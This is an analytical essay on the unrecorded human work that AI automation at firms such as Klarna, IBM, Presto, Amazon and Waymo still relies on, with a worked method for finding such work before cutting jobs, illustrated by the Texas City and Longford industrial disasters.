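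Klarna said its AI assistant handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 agents. Outsource Accelerator adds that responses came 82 percent faster and that repeat issues, where a customer comes back with the same problem, fell by 25 percent. *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, an interview summary from Klarna investor Sequoia Capital, attributes the success to clear instructions and high-quality documentation, much as a new employee would need. If so, the assistant was well prepared for the documented part of the job, but nobody had a reason to prepare it for anything agents did without being asked.

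Then, in May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had weighed too heavily in the company's decisions, and "what you end up having is lower quality." Fortune (2025) noted that in February he had said AI could already do every human job. Klarna reported no other sign of trouble, such as a rise in wrong answers, mishandled refunds or complaints, and "quality" could as easily refer to tone, patience, or the annoyance of having no one to talk to. His next remark suggests this reading, because he said it was critical for the brand that customers who want to talk to a person always can.

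The 25 percent fall in repeat issues is the figure closest to a measure of errors, and it suggests that the assistant was doing better than people had. But it doesn't capture errors when customers give up or never notice that the answer was wrong, because those customers don't come back.

Klarna then recruited freelancers rather than its old staff. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a pilot in which freelancers would log in and take work as Uber drivers do, and eventually replace the outsourced agents. A spokesperson told Fortune that these freelancers were the only exception to the policy of not replacing leavers, and that the company was still "AI-first". The AI assistant continued to handle about two-thirds of inquiries. Klarna kept its automation and its smaller workforce, but changed how it bought the human part of its customer service. ITPro reports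 that its support costs had fallen and its revenue per employee had risen, so by the company's own measures the automation had paid off.

Siemiatkowski's explanation fits the idea that managers underrate work that isn't in their figures. But promising customers that they can reach a person restores an escalation route that everyone knew existed. Nobody outside the company seems to have found errors that human agents used to correct and the assistant let through. The complaint also concerns an assistant from early 2025, built on much weaker models than today's.

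### Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. An AI "voice bot" that answered customer calls was to replace 45 of them. The bank told Cyber Daily that it planned for the bot to take simple queries so that staff could focus on complex ones that need empathy and experience.

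The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union's members said that calls were rising, managers were offering overtime, and team leaders had to answer the phones. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports that the union took the bank to the workplace relations tribunal in August, complaining that the bank was not being open about call volumes. Later that month the bank reversed the cuts and told Information Age that it had made an "error" in deciding that the 45 jobs were no longer needed.

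Even if the count the bank gave in public was right, a fall of 2,000 calls a week doesn't support cutting 45 jobs. At 38 hours each, 45 full-time workers are paid for 1,710 hours a week. To account for those hours, each call would have to take up about 51 minutes of paid time. Simple queries are surely much shorter. At ten minutes each, they would come to about 333 hours, or about nine jobs. The bank may have expected the bot to take more calls later, or it may have had other reasons for the cut.

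Commonwealth Bank didn't have to rehire anyone. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* quotes the bank as saying affected staff could stay in their current roles, move elsewhere in the bank or leave. Most or all of them must still have been there, so the case can't show what errors would have gone uncaught without them.

The case does show that the workload forecast was wrong. Telephone systems count calls and payrolls record overtime, so the evidence against the forecast wasn't hidden. Only the team leaders' role suggests hidden work. In most call centres, team leaders take difficult calls that others escalate, and they coach new staff. While they were answering ordinary calls, they had less time for either, and a count of calls answered would not have shown this. This is an inference from how call centres usually work, and neither side in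 the dispute raised it.

The union's account also deserves some caution, because the union was a party to the dispute and was claiming a victory. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says the bank reversed the cuts after weeks of pressure from members and a case before the tribunal. That pressure could have led the bank to back down even if the voice bot worked well. The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, called AI "a cover for slashing secure jobs". If she was right, the case is even weaker evidence about what the voice bot could do. Still, the bank admitted its forecast was mistaken when it had every reason to defend it, so the central fact is about as secure as anything in the four cases.

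### IBM

It is roughly true that IBM replaced its human-resources (HR) staff with an AI system called AskHR. In 2023 chief executive Arvind Krishna wrote that AI had reduced the number of HR professionals doing manual work from 700 to fewer than 50 (Fortune, 2023). He later said that AI had replaced several hundred HR workers. According to SHRM, a professional association for HR managers, IBM did not specify when the reductions took place. The usual account also says that AskHR could resolve only 94 percent of requests and that IBM had to hire people again for the other 6 percent.

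It is also unclear how much of the work AskHR took over. Nickle LaMoreaux, who runs HR at IBM, told Fortune in 2023 that automating exchanges between managers and employees had saved nearly 12,000 hours in 18 months. That is about 8,000 hours a year, or four or five full-time jobs, far fewer than 650. The figure may cover only part of the automation, and some of the 650 people may have moved to other work within HR.

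AskHR's early problem was low use rather than errors. When IBM introduced it in 2017, "nobody used it," LaMoreaux told Fortune (2024). It has since become much more useful. IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI* lists around 80 automated tasks, such as writing employment letters and changing someone's pay. The company also says HR operating costs have fallen by 40 percent.

IBM's *AI for human resources (HR)*, a page selling such systems, claims that AskHR instantly resolves 94 percent of all inquiries. But in Entrepreneur's *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO*, Ji-eun Lee, an IBM technology chief, applies that figure only to simple, routine tasks such as vacation requests and pay statements. If Lee's version is right, 6 percent of the easy requests and all the hard ones are left over. IBM's page also claims a 75 percent drop in support tickets. That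 figure may be lower than 94 percent because employees ask AskHR many small questions for which they would never have opened a ticket.

Even in the more generous version, where AskHR resolves 94 of every 100 requests, it does less than 94 percent of the work, because it handles the quick requests and leaves the slow ones. In a hypothetical example, an easy request takes an HR worker 4 minutes and any other request takes 20.

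| | Requests | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy requests, which the AI resolves | 94 | 4 | 376 |
| Other requests, which people handle | 6 | 20 | 120 |
| All requests | 100 | | 496 |

The AI removes 376 of 496 minutes, or 76 percent of the work. The 6 percent of requests that remain account for the other 24 percent. A department with 20 people doing this work would still need about five of them, but a manager who mistook the share of requests for the share of work would keep only one. The five would also look slow, because each would settle 3 requests an hour instead of about 12 now that they no longer get the easy ones.

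None of this requires hidden oversight or mistakes by the AI, though mistakes would add to the remaining work. If 3 of the 94 answers are wrong and each takes someone 20 minutes to fix, people have 180 minutes of work left for every 100 requests, and the saving drops from 76 to 64 percent. We can't tell from "resolved instantly" how many answers were right, so the true saving could be higher or lower than 64 percent.

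The same pattern may hold at Klarna. If two-thirds of the chats were work for 700 agents and the remaining third occupied 2,000 people, then each remaining chat took nearly six times as long. The outsourced agents probably answered telephones and emails too, so the real ratio may be smaller. Commonwealth Bank planned to leave the complex calls to its staff, which would also have made the average call longer as the number of calls fell.

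There is no sign that IBM rehired any of its former HR staff to do the work AskHR left over. Krishna said IBM's total employment had risen, but he was describing investment in other areas, in jobs that involve solving complex problems or dealing with customers. People Matters' *IBM fires 8,000 for AI efficiency* claims that IBM laid off about 8,000 people, mostly in HR, and then hired just as many, but it places the new jobs far from traditional HR. The 8,000 figure is also more than ten times the number of HR staff whom Krishna described as doing manual work. It may come from an IBM executive's prediction, mentioned by Entrepreneur, that AI could replace 7,800 jobs. HRKatha concludes that automating too fast hurt IBM, but it also reports that employees had become noticeably more satisfied.

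IBM's expansion of entry-level hiring comes closer to restoring a role. In HRM Asia's *IBM CHRO*, LaMoreaux explains that she needs more entry-level HR workers than she did before AskHR. They are learning to answer complex questions, and they talk to employees who have had a bad experience with the system. This is part of the work that AskHR leaves to people. But they are beginners in redesigned jobs, and LaMoreaux's main argument for hiring them is that a company that hires no juniors will have no experienced staff a few years later. At least some of their work, such as talking to employees about bad experiences with AskHR, did not exist before IBM built the system. IBM has added a new job alongside its automation, which is a reversal only in a loose sense.

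### The four cases and the six kinds of hidden work

In the table below, "documented" means a company or reporter describes people doing this work now, or describes the company offering it. "Inferred" means the work would fit what the company said or did, but nobody has described it. Even the documented entries don't establish that the people who left had been doing the same work without any record of it. The evidence for that is indirect at Ford, and there is none at the other three companies.

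| Kind of work | Ford | Klarna | Commonwealth Bank | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a case is unusual | Inferred: veterans look for faults that the requirements don't list | Inferred: "lower quality" may include missed exceptions | No evidence | Inferred: someone must see that a question is beyond AskHR |
| Supplying missing context | Documented: veterans correct the AI tools and the data that trains them | Inferred: the assistant relied on documentation | No evidence | Inferred: complex questions often need it |
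| Catching others' errors | Documented: weekly design reviews and the Explorer tailgate | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Repairing the damage | No evidence for the veterans | Inferred: a person can calm a customer and correct an account | No evidence | Documented: staff talk to employees who had a bad experience with AskHR |
| Deciding to stop or escalate | Inferred: a mandatory review could hold up a bad design | Documented: customers can ask for a person | Inferred: team leaders had less time for escalated calls | Documented: complex questions go to people |
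| Passing knowledge on | Documented: veterans train younger engineers | No evidence | Inferred: team leaders had less time to coach | Inferred: today's juniors become tomorrow's experienced staff |

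## Automated services that still rely on people out of sight

At Ford, Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and IBM, the difficulty was finding out what people had been doing before the company cut their jobs or planned to. Other companies kept people to do or check the AI's work, while customers or investors believed the software worked alone. The employer assigned this work and often logs it, so it isn't hidden oversight in the strict sense, but it can mislead managers at other companies. A restaurant owner who hears that a rival's drive-through takes 95 percent of its orders automatically may dismiss his own order-takers, not knowing that the rival's order-takers now work in another country.

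### Four roles behind an automated service

Suppose a restaurant uses AI to take drive-through orders. A remote helper might do the task when the AI can't, typing in the order herself. She might approve the AI's output, checking each order before it reaches the kitchen. She might advise the AI in difficult cases, for instance by suggesting what a mumbled word meant and leaving the software to act on it. Or she might label errors afterwards, marking mistakes in recordings so that engineers can train a better version.

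Unless the AI improves, the human work of doing tasks it can't and approving its output must grow in step with volume. If the AI fails on 30 percent of orders and the number of orders doubles, people have to type in twice as many. Approvals also double if every order needs one. Labelling needn't grow this way, because engineers only need enough examples to train the system, and serving ten times as many customers doesn't require ten times as many examples.

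Requests for advice may well rise with volume, but the work can continue even if they go unanswered. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describes how this works at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Remote staff can suggest a way past an unusual road closure, and the truck follows the suggestion only if it can do so safely. If nobody replies, the truck is supposed to pull over. A company can therefore leave some requests unanswered, though this slows the service.

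The basic measure of this dependence is the intervention rate, the share of transactions in which a person does, approves or advises on the work while it is happening. Work by Klarna's freelance agents would count, although Klarna tells its customers about them. The rate is easy to calculate, but it is also easy to distort by leaving out some of the people involved.

### Presto's 95 percent

Presto Automation sold a drive-through ordering system called Presto Voice. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, investigated how much of the work its AI did. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes the version built on Presto's own technology, which restaurants began using in September 2022. Software turned the customer's speech into text, a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India entered the order, and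 software turned the confirmation back into speech. Workers entered every order in this version and about 70 percent of orders in a more advanced version, which Presto piloted from June 2023.

Presto meanwhile told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95 percent, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If the staff step in on 5 orders out of 100 and remote agents type all 100, Presto's method gives a rate of 95 percent, while counting the agents as well gives zero. In January 2023 one Presto executive objected that investors were hearing about high accuracy when the "AI is doing NONE of the work".

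Presto used another supplier's AI at its largest customer. According to the SEC, Presto did not understand in detail how many people that system needed, and it had not verified the supplier's figures before passing them to investors. A company that sells an automated service may not know how many people the service relies on.

Presto disclosed the human role in late 2023, after learning of the investigation, and later settled without admitting or denying the findings. Its new chief executive argued in Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes* that agents were stepping in too often, limiting the AI's performance and keeping it from learning from unusual orders. He may have been right, because some of the orders counted in an intervention rate might have gone through correctly without human help.

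Presto then introduced a version without remote agents. Verdict Foodservice reports that when this version can't process an order, it hands the order to a restaurant worker. The restaurant therefore still needs someone free to take the difficult orders.

### The dispute over Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and sensors to work out what shoppers take, so they can leave without stopping at a till. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* summarises a report by the news site The Information that more than 1,000 remote workers labelled video for training and reviewed cases where the system failed. In mid-2022 they carried out about 700 reviews for every 1,000 sales, compared with Amazon's target of between 20 and 50.

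Amazon (2024) denied that Just Walk Out relied on people watching remotely. It said its staff label shopping data to improve the AI but don't watch live video to produce receipts. An executive repeated the denial about live viewing in Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024). Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn’t Killing Just Walk Out* says the claims of heavy human intervention had "no factual basis". But Pixel Envy's *Amazon’s ‘Just Walk Out’ Technology Is an Illusion* notes that Amazon also told Gizmodo that a "small minority" of transactions did need human review.

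These statements conflict less than they seem to. Amazon emails the receipt after the shopper has left, so a worker could check a recording before the receipt goes out without watching live video. The Information's figure is nearly two years older than Amazon's reply, and the system may have improved in between. If workers reviewed 50 of every 1,000 sales, Amazon would meet its target, and the reviewed sales would still be a small minority.

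Pixel Envy inferred from the older figure that only 30 percent of transactions were fully automatic. That is correct only if no sale was reviewed more than once. A large grocery shop might need several reviews, in which case more than 30 percent of sales went through without review.

The purpose of the reviews matters more than their exact number. If workers were correcting receipts before customers got them, Amazon would have needed twice as many reviews for twice as many sales. If they were mostly labelling past purchases for training, Amazon could have cut back once the AI was good enough. The Information describes both kinds of work but does not say how much of each there was, and Amazon stressed the labelling in its reply.

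### Nate and the investor who asked

Nate was marketed as an app that could buy things from any online shop with a single tap. In April 2025 American prosecutors and the SEC charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with defrauding investors. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Nate's automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand.

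According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an investment fund employee asked Saniger in February 2020 how often "a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that the automation succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time, and above 99 percent on the most important sites. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually every order at the time. The fund invested $4 million five weeks later.

The same employee had also tried the app, and the purchase had gone through, but this proved little because a person typing in the order would have produced the same result. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those people's orders promptly. The company had a dashboard showing its automation rate, which would have been better evidence, but prosecutors say Saniger restricted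 access to it and called the data a trade secret.

MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that Saniger pleaded not guilty, so the claims against him remain allegations. According to *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, he reportedly said in 2022, after a news article questioned Nate's use of AI, that the company used people only to manage payment risk, to label data and train the AI, and to complete purchases in certain "edge cases". Many legitimate services use people in these ways, but prosecutors allege that people completed nearly all of Nate's purchases.

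### How many cars one Waymo helper serves

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has disclosed enough about its remote staff for outsiders to calculate a ratio. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that on 3 February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote staff. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of its remote staff work in the Philippines.

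Two weeks later, Waymo told Markey that about 70 helpers are on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles that drives more than 4 million miles a week. The helpers respond when a car sends a request, usually for a few seconds, and don't watch the cars continuously. The car can reject their advice, and Waymo said the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a helper answers. Tesla, by contrast, told Markey that its remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.

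Waymo withheld its request rate and its ratio of helpers to vehicles as confidential. An approximate ratio follows from the other figures:

3,000 vehicles ÷ 70 helpers on duty ≈ 43 vehicles per helper.

The mileage rules out the suspicion that people secretly drive the cars. Seventy helpers on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week. If each drove one car at a time, they would have to average 340 miles an hour to cover 4 million miles a week.

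The figure of 43 vehicles per helper counts only helpers on duty. Keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four people, so Waymo probably employs around 300 helpers, or one for every ten vehicles. Comparing Waymo's helpers on duty with another company's full payroll would make Waymo look about four times as automated as it is. The figure also includes parked and charging cars, which need little help, so each helper on duty probably serves fewer than 43 cars on the road.

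The ratio also leaves out how long each intervention takes. In a hypothetical case, one helper supports 43 cars that each send two requests an hour. If each request takes 20 seconds, the helper is busy for about 29 minutes of the hour. If each car instead sends one request every two hours but each request takes four minutes, the helper has 86 minutes of work each hour, so a queue builds up even though the cars need help only a quarter as often.

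It also doesn't show how much depends on the answer. Waymo's helpers check whether a car is clean, but they also suggest paths around obstacles. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a helper. Waymo says it designs its cars to refuse unsafe suggestions and tests this with every software release. The incident shows that a few seconds of advice can matter, though one case can't establish how often that safeguard fails.

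The ratio may be out of date as well. In its February letter, Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid trips a week across six cities. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September. Waymo's cars there drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Empty cars can need help too, so miles are a better basis for comparison than trips.

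### What to ask about the people behind a service

Customers can start by asking for the intervention rate, counting everyone who steps in, whoever employs them. The answer should separate the four roles and give the average length of an intervention. Markey's office found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their helpers intervene. The refusals don't prove that the rates are high. Waymo said the figures would help its competitors, and May Mobility, another of the seven, said that companies measure interventions too differently for a fair comparison. A customer can address both objections by writing a definition into the contract and agreeing to keep the figures private.

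It also helps to know how many people are on shift at the busiest and quietest hours, where they work, and what their training allows them to do. About half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Markey considers this a safety risk. Waymo replies that it trains them on local road rules and leaves the most complex emergencies to a team in the United States.

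Customers can face delays when the people behind an automated service are absent or too busy. Prosecutors say this happened to Nate's customers in October 2021, when a natural disaster in the Philippines created a backlog of purchases. According to the indictment, quoted by PhilSTAR Life, Saniger then had an employee set up a backup call centre in Romania.

When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo had too few people working to help its cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, but the spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that Waymo vehicles delayed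 an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires. Waymo apologised. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software.

An average ratio of cars to helpers doesn't show what happens when a power cut makes many cars need help at once. If 5 percent of 3,000 cars send a request in the same minute, 70 helpers face 150 requests. When a car waits in the road for confirmation, the helper is approving its next move rather than giving optional advice, so the number of helpers has to keep up with the number of waiting cars. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it would reduce the number of cars available if its helpers became overloaded.

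Finally, it matters whether the rate of human intervention is falling, and why. Waymo says its requests per mile have dropped materially, without giving numbers. If the rate halves while mileage doubles, the same staff can handle the requests, provided the remaining ones don't take longer. But the rate can also fall because the work got easier. Amazon now favours Just Walk Out for small shops, where people buy only a few things, which alone would probably reduce reviews per sale. A useful comparison therefore covers the same kind of shop, road or order in both periods. It should also include the errors that got through, because interventions fall when tired helpers stop noticing mistakes.

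## Finding the unrecorded work before a job is cut

A company must know who steps in before it can count how often they do. If nobody has recorded the work, someone has to look for it, which is much easier while the people who do it still work there. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, told Bussewitz that organisations spend too little time working out how their work gets done and where people add value.

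The search described here has six steps: listing the unusual cases, watching the work, interviewing people about particular incidents, tracing corrections through the records, finding out whom people phone when something looks wrong, and sorting the findings. The example is an invented insurer with twelve people handling household claims. It plans to let an AI system decide claims of up to £5,000 and keep only six of them.

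### Listing unusual cases and watching the work

An analyst can start by asking four of the handlers which claims they remember and why. The analyst can then add complaints, reopened claims, claims that took unusually long, and seasonal claims such as those for storms and frozen pipes. Half a day should produce 20 or 30 cases. The list will leave out anything that has not happened yet. It will also miss problems that the handlers solve so easily that they no longer think of them as unusual, so somebody also has to watch the handlers work.

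Watching people work can reveal tasks their employer doesn't know about, as Xerox learned in the 1980s when the anthropologist Julian Orr followed its photocopier repair technicians. Xerox thought the job consisted of following manuals that led from an error code to a repair. Books in Progress calls what Orr found "grotesquely different." Technicians swapped stories about strange machines over meals, and used them to diagnose faults that the manuals didn't cover. A manager who saw only the repair times might have cut the long lunches without knowing that they helped with repairs. In one case, which Brown and Duguid retell, a machine's error codes didn't match its real fault. The technician called in a specialist, who was also baffled, and the two traded stories about earlier machines until they found an explanation that fitted.

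In *Making Work Visible* (1995), Lucy Suchman, another anthropologist at Xerox, described a law firm where staff entered details of documents into a database so that lawyers could search them during a case. A senior lawyer thought the job so mindless that chimpanzees could do it. Suchman's team watched the staff work and found that they had to interpret the documents and judge how to describe them. Suchman observed that the better service work is done, the less visible it is to the people who benefit from it.

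Both studies show that skilled judgment can go unnoticed by people in the same company. They describe a few workplaces in detail, so we can't estimate from them how often this happens or how many errors would have got through without that judgment.

Watching people work also shows whether they use the software that is supposed to replace them. *Workplace Studies*, a collection of such observational research, notes that organisations often ignore new systems or use only a small part of what they can do.

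The method is slow, since following four of the insurer's handlers for two days each would take an analyst eight days. People may also work more carefully when someone is watching. The method is also poor at catching rare events. In *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*, a review of ways to study control-room work for Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, Brabazon and Conlin (2001) concluded that direct observation identifies the obvious issues but is unlikely to capture the infrequent, busy emergencies that matter most.

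### Interviewing people about particular incidents

The analyst has to rely on people's memories to learn about rare events. The critical decision method is an interview technique for drawing out the judgment behind a difficult decision. The psychologist Gary Klein developed it in 1988 with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco while studying fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute, according to *Critical Decision Method* on his website. The interviewer picks one real, non-routine event and goes over it several times, asking for more detail each time.

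Suppose a handler named Ines once stopped a £4,200 payment for a burst pipe although the paperwork was complete. If the interviewer asked how she spots a bad claim, she might say "experience". These questions should get further:

1. To choose the incident: "Can you tell me about a claim that you stopped and that someone else might have paid?"
2. To build a timeline: "What happened first? When did you begin to doubt it? What did you do next?"
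3. To find out what she noticed: "What were you looking at or listening to at that moment? Did it remind you of another claim? What else did you consider doing?"
4. To test the explanation: "What would have made you pay it? What would somebody in their first month have done?"

Ines now remembers that the plumber's invoice was dated Saturday, but the customer had told her by phone that nobody could come before Tuesday. She would have paid the claim if the invoice had been dated Tuesday. The insurer has learned that its AI system will need a record of phone calls as well as the claim file.

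The method has uncovered knowledge that experts struggled to put into words. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used it in 1993 with nurses who cared for premature babies and could often tell that a baby had an infection before the test results came back. The nurses tended to credit intuition, but when they described particular babies, they named specific signs, including some missing from the medical literature of the time.

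An interview like this takes about two hours, and writing it up takes longer, so six would take the analyst about a week. People answer from memory, and those who know how a case ended may remember their early doubts as stronger than they were. Ines's story also doesn't show how often she stops a bad claim. And because the interviewer asks for difficult cases, the small corrections she makes every day may never come up.

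### Following corrections through the records

Small corrections sometimes leave records that nobody has thought to collect. The insurer can search for payments changed before they went out, reopened claims, cancelled letters, and files edited by someone who wasn't responsible for them. A language model can search years of case notes for phrases such as "customer rang to say". The analyst would need about four days, mostly to check what the results mean. Handlers will leave no trace when they correct a wrong figure before saving the page, or lean over and tell a colleague to "check that again".

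The disaster at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, shows how much a company can overlook in records it already has. On 23 March 2005, workers there were restarting a processing unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower for more than three hours without draining any. The tower overflowed, and the explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, or CSB, examined computer records of that startup and the 18 before it. The written procedure told operators to fill the tower to the middle of its gauge's range. In 15 of the 19 startups, the liquid rose above that range, so the operators could no longer tell how much was in the tower. They often filled it that high deliberately, because they knew that too little liquid could damage the furnace. Engineers and supervisors told investigators that they hadn't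 known, although managers had access to the data all along. BP had not investigated any of the 18 earlier startups as abnormal.

The operators' habit was unrecorded know-how, but it was dangerous because it protected them from a low level, the danger they understood, while exposing them to the less familiar danger of a high level. A company that looks for hidden work will find some practices that it should stop.

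It should also draw on more than one source. The CSB documented eight serious incidents over ten years involving the stack from which the liquid escaped in 2005. Three were in no database, and investigators had to piece the history together from interviews, logbooks, environmental reports and the fire department's records.

### Asking who gets the telephone call

For a week, each of the insurer's handlers could note every call or message that amounts to "can you look at this?", along with its subject and who answered. This would take each handler a few minutes a day and the analyst perhaps a day and a half. Suppose the notes show that half of these requests go to Tom, who settles the fewest claims in the office and was first on the insurer's list of people to let go.

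In *Transforming Work* (1995), the anthropologist Patricia Sachs described a telephone company that treated technicians' calls to each other as wasted time. The technicians used to call each other about difficult faults and work them out together. The company then introduced a ticketing system that divided repairs into separate jobs and passed each job from one worker to the next. This made the work easier to schedule and measure, but it left no place for the conversations in which technicians had solved problems and newer ones had learned from the more experienced. Thoresen likewise found in *Learning at work* that people who monitored a telecommunications company's long-distance network did most of their learning through the work itself.

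Shared software need not have this effect. *Evolving with Notes* describes a customer-support department that built on such a system over two years to change how its staff divided work, collaborated and used what they knew. The outcome seems to depend on whether the design lets people consult each other, so it helps to find out whom they consult before choosing the design.

A week of notes will leave out advice that people give without being asked and questions that nobody knows to ask. Such unasked questions mattered in an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford, in Victoria, Australia, on 25 September 1998. Pumps that circulated warm oil had stopped, and a vessel that normally ran at about 100°C cooled for hours, perhaps to −48°C, which is cold enough to make steel brittle. Workers restarted the warm oil, hoping to stop a leak in a neighbouring vessel, and the cold vessel cracked. The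 escaping gas exploded, killing two men and injuring eight people.

Esso had earlier moved the engineers who monitored the Longford plant's operation to Melbourne, about two hours' drive away. The royal commission on the explosion, quoted in the coroner's findings, *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, concluded that the move had a lasting effect because the operators lost knowledge they used to pick up from the engineers, and the engineers lost their close knowledge of the plant. Telephone calls and site visits "did not provide the same opportunities for informal exchanges". On the day of the explosion, nobody at Longford had an experienced engineer's understanding of what the cold could do to the equipment.

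An Esso manager told the commission that the move was irrelevant because the engineers could see much of the plant's data from Melbourne and the plant manager was an engineer himself. But the plant manager was away that day, and remote data helps only if someone is watching it and knows what the workers are about to do. The workers could have telephoned Melbourne, but they had no reason to ask about a danger they didn't recognise. According to the judge who later sentenced Esso for safety offences, only one man on the site did recognise it. That man, a maintenance fitter who left just before the explosion, had learned about the danger in the navy.

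The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* summarises the commission's conclusion as a failure to equip employees with appropriate knowledge. The commission did not treat the engineers' move as the main cause, but the move was one way the plant lost that knowledge, and Esso had made it without assessing the risk. Esso had also cut the number of supervisors. The commission had difficulty judging whether this contributed, and said only that assessing the change beforehand might have exposed weaknesses in training, procedures and communication.

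The World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan source, reports that Esso cut 224 jobs between 1992 and 1998, or 16 percent of its workforce, and halved its maintenance staff. It accuses the commission of minimising the cost-cutting behind these decisions. The job figures are compatible with the commission's account, but they don't show which of the lost workers would have prevented the explosion.

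### Sorting the findings

The insurer can now assign each finding to one of the six kinds of hidden work and decide what should happen to that work after the job is cut.

| Finding | Step that revealed it | Kind of hidden work | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines doubted an invoice because of a remark on the telephone | Interview | Noticing that a case is unusual | Give the AI system the call records |
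| Handlers know that one builder always quotes without tax | Watching | Supplying missing context | A note on the builder's record |
| Handlers correct totals that colleagues have copied wrongly | Records | Catching others' errors | An automatic comparison with the invoice |
| A handler calms customers who have been paid twice and arranges repayment | List of unusual cases | Repairing the damage | Keep a person for this |
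| Tom holds back the day's payments when a total looks wrong | Telephone notes | Deciding to stop or escalate | Give the authority to a named person |
| Tom explains old policies to new handlers | Telephone notes | Passing knowledge on | Write some of it down; keep someone who knows the rest |

Three of the six findings need only better data or a simple check. The other three need a person, though the same person may be able to handle more than one.

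Sorting takes about a day, which brings the analyst's total to 20 days. At £300 a day, that costs £6,000, plus the handlers' time. Cutting six salaries of £30,000 would save £180,000 a year, so the £6,000 is about 3 percent of the first year's saving in wages. A neat table can make the search look more complete than it is. It also doesn't show whether six people could do all the listed work on a bad day.

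### One operator for three units at Texas City

BP asked that question about the control room at the Texas City refinery but did not fully act on the answer. In 1999 it cut the refinery's costs by about a quarter and merged two control-room jobs into one. It later gave the same operator a third unit to run. BP estimated that running all three units in normal conditions took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift. On the day of the explosion, the operator was also starting up part of one unit.

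According to the CSB, BP's internal reviews of these changes, in 1999 and 2001, had called for a second control-room operator during startups. Managers brought one in only for certain parts of the process, not for the part that went wrong. The supervisor who knew the unit left that morning for a family emergency, and nobody with experience of the unit replaced him. A colleague who could have helped was overseeing contractors and training two new operators.

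The CSB states that the unit had too few people for a startup. But its list of root causes is long, and one item covers staffing, training and work schedules together. Senior executives had focused on minor injuries and neglected the risk of major accidents. The tower had no automatic protection against overfilling, and the stack had no flare to burn off escaping gas safely. Managers had let the startup go ahead with instruments they knew were faulty. Everyone who died was in or near temporary offices that BP had placed too close to the unit.

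A second operator might not have prevented the explosion, because they would have seen the same false gauge reading. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the gauge showed about 8 feet of liquid when the tower held 158. But the flows into and out of the unit appeared on separate screens, and someone with time to compare them could have realised that the tower was filling. The operator had also worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, so a rested colleague might have noticed what he missed.

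In *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (March 2025), the CSB judged that the disaster would have been less likely if BP had assessed the safety effects of its staffing and organisational changes. By then, the board had accepted the action taken on 25 of its 26 recommendations. In the remaining one, it had asked the US workplace-safety regulator to make companies review the risks of changes such as job cuts.

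### Testing a smaller team against its worst day

Accident reports seldom name staffing as a cause. Brabazon and Conlin suggest this may be because the deepest cuts were recent when they wrote, because the link is hard to prove, and because investigators take the number of staff as given and look for the cause elsewhere. Brabazon and Conlin therefore developed a way to test staffing before an accident. HSE had asked for it after seeing chemical plants reduce their operating teams.

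The method tests whether a proposed team could detect a dangerous event, diagnose it and bring the plant back to a safe state in time. It doesn't calculate how many people a plant needs. The assessors, who include experienced and inexperienced operators, choose scenarios that have the worst consequences and create the most work. For each scenario, they work through up to eight trees of mostly yes-or-no questions. Three trees cover detection and five cover diagnosis and recovery.

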